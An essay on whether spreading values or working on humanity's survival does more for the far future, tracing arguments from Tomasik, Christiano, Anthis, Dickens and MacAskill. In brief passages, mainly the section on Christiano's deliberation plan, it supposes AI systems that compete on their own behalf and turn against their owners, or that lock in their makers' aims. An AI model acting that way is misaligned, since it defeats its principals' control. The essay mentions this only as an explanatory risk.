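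Baumann also defended advocacy as ordinary politics, in which people follow their own priorities, including spreading their values, and the groups later compromise, for example in a parliament. He admitted that this falls short of the theoretical best but thought it was robust. In the example, each group ends up with 40, because the campaigns cancel out and the parliament divides the future equally, as it would have done without them. So Baumann hasn't shown that the groups couldn't do better. But ordinary politics doesn't require anyone to trust their rivals, and if one group holds back while its rival campaigns, it gets only 36.9.

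Animals don't fit the example because they can't campaign or agree to stop. Spreading concern for them could count as a form of cooperation, since it gets people to act in the animals' interests. But if everyone agreed to stop campaigning, each party might gain while the animals lost their only representatives. Christiano's claim that everyone would prefer a truce covers only those able to join one, which is a serious gap when the advocacy is meant to protect those who can't.

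### Where argument ends and self-promotion begins

Baumann divided the effects of advocacy into two parts. One gives people reasons on both sides and leads them towards the view they would hold after reflection. The other only promotes the advocate's own values, and he thought only this part raised a problem about cooperation. Tomasik makes much the same distinction in his note, but a single leaflet can have both effects.

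Tomasik tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable persuasion by asking how the listener would regard the method. If an activist changes someone's mind about the death penalty with evidence, logic or a clear thought experiment, most people would think she had helped that person. They would object if she used deceptive images, ominous music or smears. It is reasonable to refuse some changes in values outright. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want to kill people and knew that the pill would lead him to.

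This suggests asking whether a campaign would still be worth running if its opponents matched every dollar. Two lobby groups that rely on manipulation would both gain by cutting back, because their efforts cancel each other out. Two groups that make good arguments might have reason to continue even if public opinion never moved, since people would understand the question better. Tomasik added that this kind of debate could still be a poorer use of money than projects that clearly benefit everyone.

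The check works less well for people who don't want to hear the arguments. Tomasik imagined Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Joe regards every attempt to persuade him as underhanded, so by Tomasik's standard even a sound argument harms him. Tomasik accepted that this was technically true, but replied that any compromise would still be more than 99% against slavery because Joe's side has so little power. He added that Joe might agree to listen in return for, say, a couple of extra shirts.

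That reasoning gives the right answer only because Joe's side has already lost. In the mid-eighteenth century, when people who shared his view held most of the power, it would have given abolitionists very little in a compromise, and enslaved people, who had by far the most at stake, almost nothing. Tomasik said, though, that a bargain should reflect how much power each side will have in the future, rather than how many people agree with it now. That would have helped the abolitionists only if they had known they would win, which they couldn't. They may have won partly because they kept arguing with people who didn't want to listen.

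## Whether changed values last, and what to do instead

For anyone who shares Christiano's view of other people's futures, it matters little how long a change in values lasts. On that view, a group as small as Bob's does more good by working on survival, even if every convert's values last forever. Bob thinks those futures are worth almost nothing, so his choice between the two kinds of work depends on how long the change lasts.

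Michael Dickens gave his whole donation budget to animal charities in 2014 and 2015, partly because he thought they spread good values, and then came to doubt it. In *On values spreading* (2015), he quotes Christiano's estimate that if another 10% of the world came to share Christiano's values, the effect on later values would make the future less than 1% better. Dickens reads this as a tenfold discount on any change made today. Cutting Tomasik's Y from 5% to 0.5% raises the ratio from 0.22 to 2.2, which favors survival work.

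The estimate also depends on how good Christiano thinks other people's values are. Suppose that the share of people who hold his values becomes the share of the future run on them, and that the rest is worth a tenth as much to him. Permanently converting 10% of the world would then raise the future's value from 0.1 to 0.19, on a scale where his ideal is 1. That is a 90% improvement, so about 99% of the change would have to vanish for the gain to fall below 1%. But if he thought other people's values were more than about 91% as good as his own, the gain would be under 1% even if nothing faded. The estimate could reflect either of his two claims, so it is poor evidence for the one about persistence.

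### Why a change might fade

Four months after *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano wrote *Influencing the Far Future* (2013) for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. He thought most changes would "wash out" long before a million years had passed. Either society keeps varying until the change makes no predictable difference, or it settles into a state it would have reached anyway. To last, a change has to move society from one stable state to another.

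Extinction is a lasting change, since life might never return. A change in values might also last if a civilization had the technology to make its successors share its values, and they did the same for theirs. Christiano listed this as a possible lasting change in October, though he had called it far-fetched in June. The two statements are compatible because the October version depends on very advanced technology, but in October he seems to take the possibility more seriously than the word "far-fetched" suggests.

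Baumann collected several reasons to expect changes in values to fade. Campaigns provoke opposition, and the Westboro Baptist Church's anti-gay advocacy may have produced more activists for the other side. Technology may drive values, in which case slavery ended because industry made it obsolete rather than because of abolitionist advocacy. The frequency of disease in a region may also shape what its people value. Most of the positions people campaigned for in the past no longer matter to anyone.

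Some of his answers are stronger than others. Democracy, feminism and anti-racism changed whole societies, which is hard to explain if values always revert, but their modern forms are too recent to show that values can last for millennia. Concern for animals speeds up work on meat grown from cells, so values also influence technology. Converts could also increase the original effect by recruiting others. His claim that ideas like concern for animals provoke no organised opposition is weaker, since Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cell-grown meat in 2024. Utilitronium may lack organised opponents only because hardly anyone has heard of it.

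Baumann's best answer is that advocacy recruits people, some of whom may be working on advanced AI when somebody has to make the important choices. Their values need to last only as long as their careers, and it doesn't matter if the next generation reverts to the old ones. This is a good reason to recruit, but it means Bob is paying for labour rather than a lasting change in values, and he should ask whether he could hire that labour without converting anyone. If his recruits spend their careers making AI less likely to kill everyone, they are doing the survival work that Tomasik contrasted with advocacy.

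### If values are about to be fixed

Fading also matters less if value lock-in happens soon, meaning that the values that govern society become very hard to change, perhaps permanently. An AI that ran a country's army and economy, for example, could keep pursuing its makers' aims long after they had died. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, adds that humanity might send out colony ships too fast for any later change in values to reach them.

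For illustration, the table shows how Tomasik's ratio, which starts at 0.22, would change if a gain in support shrank by the same proportion every 25-year generation until lock-in stopped the decline. Survival work is the better choice wherever the ratio is above 1.

| Lost each generation | Lock-in after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
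| 10% | 0.34 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 19 | about 1,650 |

Advocacy is the better choice in all three rows if lock-in comes within a century, and the worse choice in all three if it takes a millennium. But lock-in may never come. If a gain that is never locked in eventually disappears, then at a 10% loss per generation, the chance of lock-in in a hundred years must be above about one in three for Bob to prefer advocacy.

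Dickens thought extinction considerably more likely than a lock-in of bad values that left humanity alive. Tomasik disagreed in the comments. He argued that if human-level AI arrives this century and the chance of extinction is 20%, people stay in control of AI in the other 80%. In most of those futures, he expected the AI to favour particular values or let particular groups make most of the decisions. He pointed out that even in democracies, the wealthy have far more power than ordinary citizens. Dickens replied that this hadn't occurred to him in many hours of thinking about the subject, and that it made him less confident that he could reason about the far future at all.

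Tomasik's point weakens his own formula, which gives each of the N competitors an equal say. If a head of state or a company's board chooses the values, 250 extra supporters among 500 million people would probably not affect the choice. Early influence would then last only if it reached the few people who choose. Dickens recognized this. Although he opposed values spreading in general, he thought that persuading AI researchers to care about animals might be the best thing anyone could do at the time, and he knew of nobody doing it.

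Every other faction faces the same deadline. A commenter on Anthis's essay imagined Christians, egalitarians, libertarians and nationalists each concluding that they had to secure the universe for their values before it was too late. If they all act on that conclusion, they end up in the contest Christiano wanted to avoid, with far more at stake. They could instead agree to prevent lock-in, or at least delay it.

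### Widening the moral circle or aligning AI

Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies extend moral concern. His essay compares moral circle expansion with AI alignment, research meant to ensure that advanced AI behaves as its designers intend. He took alignment to be effective altruists' favourite way to reduce extinction risk.

He thought preventing extinction and widening the moral circle were similar in scale. Preventing extinction makes the difference between nothing and whatever future humanity would have built, while widening the moral circle could make the difference between a terrible future and an excellent one. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, the second difference is twice as large, but he gave a factor of two little weight because many other uncertainties were larger. He was influenced more by his pessimism about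 the future people would build by default. He intuitively estimated a roughly 5% to 30% chance that the moral circle would never include all sentient beings, and he thought the expected value of the far future was close to zero. If so, making that future more likely would achieve little.

Anthis thought alignment was slightly more tractable than spreading values, because he guessed that technical research was easier than changing a society. He considered this the most convincing argument against his own position.

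Whether widening the moral circle is more neglected than AI alignment depends on which organisations are counted. Anthis's institute was the only organisation he knew of in effective altruism that explicitly worked to widen the moral circle for the sake of the far future, whereas several institutes, and parts of DeepMind and OpenAI, worked on alignment. But if farmed-animal charities are included, the two causes had similar funding in 2016, with about $7.5 million for Animal Charity Evaluators and the charities it rated highest, and an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work. Anthis expected money for alignment to grow faster, since people have a selfish interest in AI that does what they want.

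Gregory Lewis offered the institute $1,000 if Anthis published the essay, then wrote the main criticism underneath it. Lewis doubted that AI designers' concern for animals would often decide how the future went. Designers without that concern might still build a system that learned values well enough to avoid their mistake. Designers who cared about every sentient being might still be selfish, hold bad views on some other moral question, or be caught in an arms race. He thought Anthis's ranking made sense only if people had to be morally faultless to build an AI that didn't go morally wrong.

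Lewis also thought the usual campaigns were poorly targeted, and argued that anyone who wants AI designers to care about animals should consider opening a petting zoo at DeepMind before trying to abolish factory farming. Anthis answered that such direct outreach would provoke a backlash, and that it is hard to shift researchers' attitudes far from their society's.

Another commenter had a better reply to Lewis, based on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell proposed AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and would value animals as much as humans do. If the public were indifferent to animals, such AI would be too. The importance of animal advocacy may therefore depend on whether AI is designed to act on the preferences people have or on those they would have after reflection. Lewis's criticism is much stronger if AI acts on preferences after reflection,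 although Anthis expected people's starting values to affect even those.

### Survival as a way to buy time

People who disagree about what the future should contain can mostly agree that humanity should survive. Dickens called work on survival a hedge, both for this reason and because it gives humanity longer to find better values. He believed he had reflected on his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9% of people, but that still left about 7 million who had reflected as carefully. Many of them disagreed with him, so he expected to be wrong about something.

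Dickens also thought moral concern was already spreading, so promoting it was less urgent than protecting civilization, which he gave perhaps a 20% chance of collapsing in the next hundred years. He found little evidence that animal charities change anyone's values. It is hard to measure even whether they reduce meat-eating, and someone who gives up eggs may not raise children who care about digital minds. But he admitted that the evidence for work on preventing extinction was weak too.

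Anthis objected that extra time helps only if people use it well. Survival keeps both good and bad options open. Suppose 40% of surviving futures would be worth 1 and 60% would be worth −1, so survival is worth −0.2 on average. Now suppose that people heading for a bad future have a probability *c* of noticing and turning it into one worth 0. Survival is then worth −0.2 + 0.6*c*, which is positive only if *c* is above one in three. Someone already pessimistic about humanity has no obvious reason to believe it is that high. They may also worry that an advanced civilization would be almost impossible to stop once it had spread beyond the solar system.

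### Making deliberation go better

One way to increase *c* is to improve deliberation, the reflection carried out by a whole society. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Christiano listed better collective decision-making among popular approaches to the far future, without endorsing any of them. His examples were the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use betting markets to guide decisions and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. He reasoned that if most people's goals are roughly good, bad outcomes come disproportionately from mistakes, and people who think better should make fewer of them.

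Years later Christiano described a more ambitious aim, decoupling deliberation from competition. He feared that competition would push people to hand power to whatever AI was available first and to adopt whichever ideologies spread most easily. Two rivals could agree to stop competing until they knew what they wanted, but they would have to halt much of their economic growth as well as any war, because growth could also give one of them an advantage. He suggested that each rival could instead have an AI compete on its behalf. The AIs would earn money, fight if they had to and keep their owners safe while the owners took time to think. The owners would tell the AIs only later how to use what they had gained.

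The plan requires AI that is both aligned and competent. Otherwise, a rival's best strategy might be to empower systems that compete on their own behalf and eventually act against their owner.

It also needs rules. Communities might forbid some kinds of manipulation, or agree that nobody will race ahead. Christiano was most inclined to restrict certain binding commitments, because he thought avoidable errors would become permanent mainly through the power to lock in a mistaken view. He would keep some harmless competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. He imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, though he wasn't sure they would get that long. He estimated that delaying space colonization by a year would lose only about a billionth of the future's value.

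Moral advocacy doesn't go away under this plan. People need to talk to each other to reflect, and those conversations also give them chances to manipulate, so Christiano didn't expect reflection and manipulation to separate completely. He also saw that agreement could come too late. Two rivals might be willing to promise to respect each other while neither knew who would end up with more power, but if their talks were slow and the competition was fast, one might be far ahead before they had agreed on anything.

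Wei Dai, whose earlier comments had inspired much of what Christiano wrote about persuasion, suspected that people deliberate as well as they do only because of competition. In Dai's account, modern standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions do. Dai also pointed out that people often argue to show intelligence or loyalty, and wondered what would happen to this habit once AI competed on their behalf.

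Dai thought it very likely that failures of deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Even so, he considered the problem about as important as AI alignment, with 10 to 100 times less investment. He saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with worse standards. Dai replied that nobody could have such evidence without seeing the far future, though plenty of decline was already visible. If Dai is right, a long and peaceful period of reflection could leave people with worse values than they started with, and the optimism behind Christiano's 2013 argument would be badly misplaced.

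### The debate since 2025

William MacAskill's essays for Forethought have moved attention from whether humanity survives to how good its future will be. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes a deliberately extreme case in which humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, but its future would achieve only 1% of its potential value. The shortfall in quality is then almost 10,000 times as large a problem as the risk of extinction. There is a 1% chance of losing a future worth 1% of its potential to extinction, and a 99% chance that humanity survives but misses 99% of that potential.

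The figure compares the sizes of two whole problems, and nobody can solve either completely. With the same inputs, raising quality by one percentage point is worth 99 times as much as raising survival by one point, so someone who found quality a hundred times harder to improve should work on survival. Like Forethought's milder example, the calculation doesn't favour spreading values over other ways of improving the future.

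In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether to put extra effort into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which humanity survives. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025), a participant called zdgroff thought a future in which humanity survives would probably be good, but not robustly so. zdgroff considered work to improve that future more robustly positive, if it was possible at all, and suspected it wasn't much less tractable than preventing extinction. This reasoning would apply just as well to improving institutions as to spreading values. Another participant, alene, came close to Tomasik's original argument, saying that most people already have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity, so effective altruists should use their more unusual concern for others' suffering to make sure the future isn't full of it. That argument favours spreading this particular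 concern.

MacAskill has since made proposals of both kinds. In an interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, he argued that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several in a coalition are unlikely to all do so at once. If the members wrote a constitution for AI together, they would also be less likely to make the AI loyal to a single head of state. This would keep choices open, and people can support it without agreeing on what to choose.

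They also discussed whether superintelligent AI could help people pay for things that each of them cares about only a little, such as ending poverty. At present, everyone can leave the cost to somebody else. If AI could arrange for people to contribute together, their mild concern might be enough to achieve what now takes committed activists. That might help animals too, because many people would prefer them not to suffer but won't pay much to prevent it. Advocates would still have to make sure that people had this mild concern and extended it to minds that look nothing like an animal.

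On MacAskill's "saturation view", diversity is valuable in itself, so a universe filled with copies of one ideal experience would be worth much less than Bob supposes. Anyone who accepts this view has a reason to resist every plan to fill space with a single thing. But it is a contested moral view, and Bob could fairly complain that anyone who promotes it is spreading values too.
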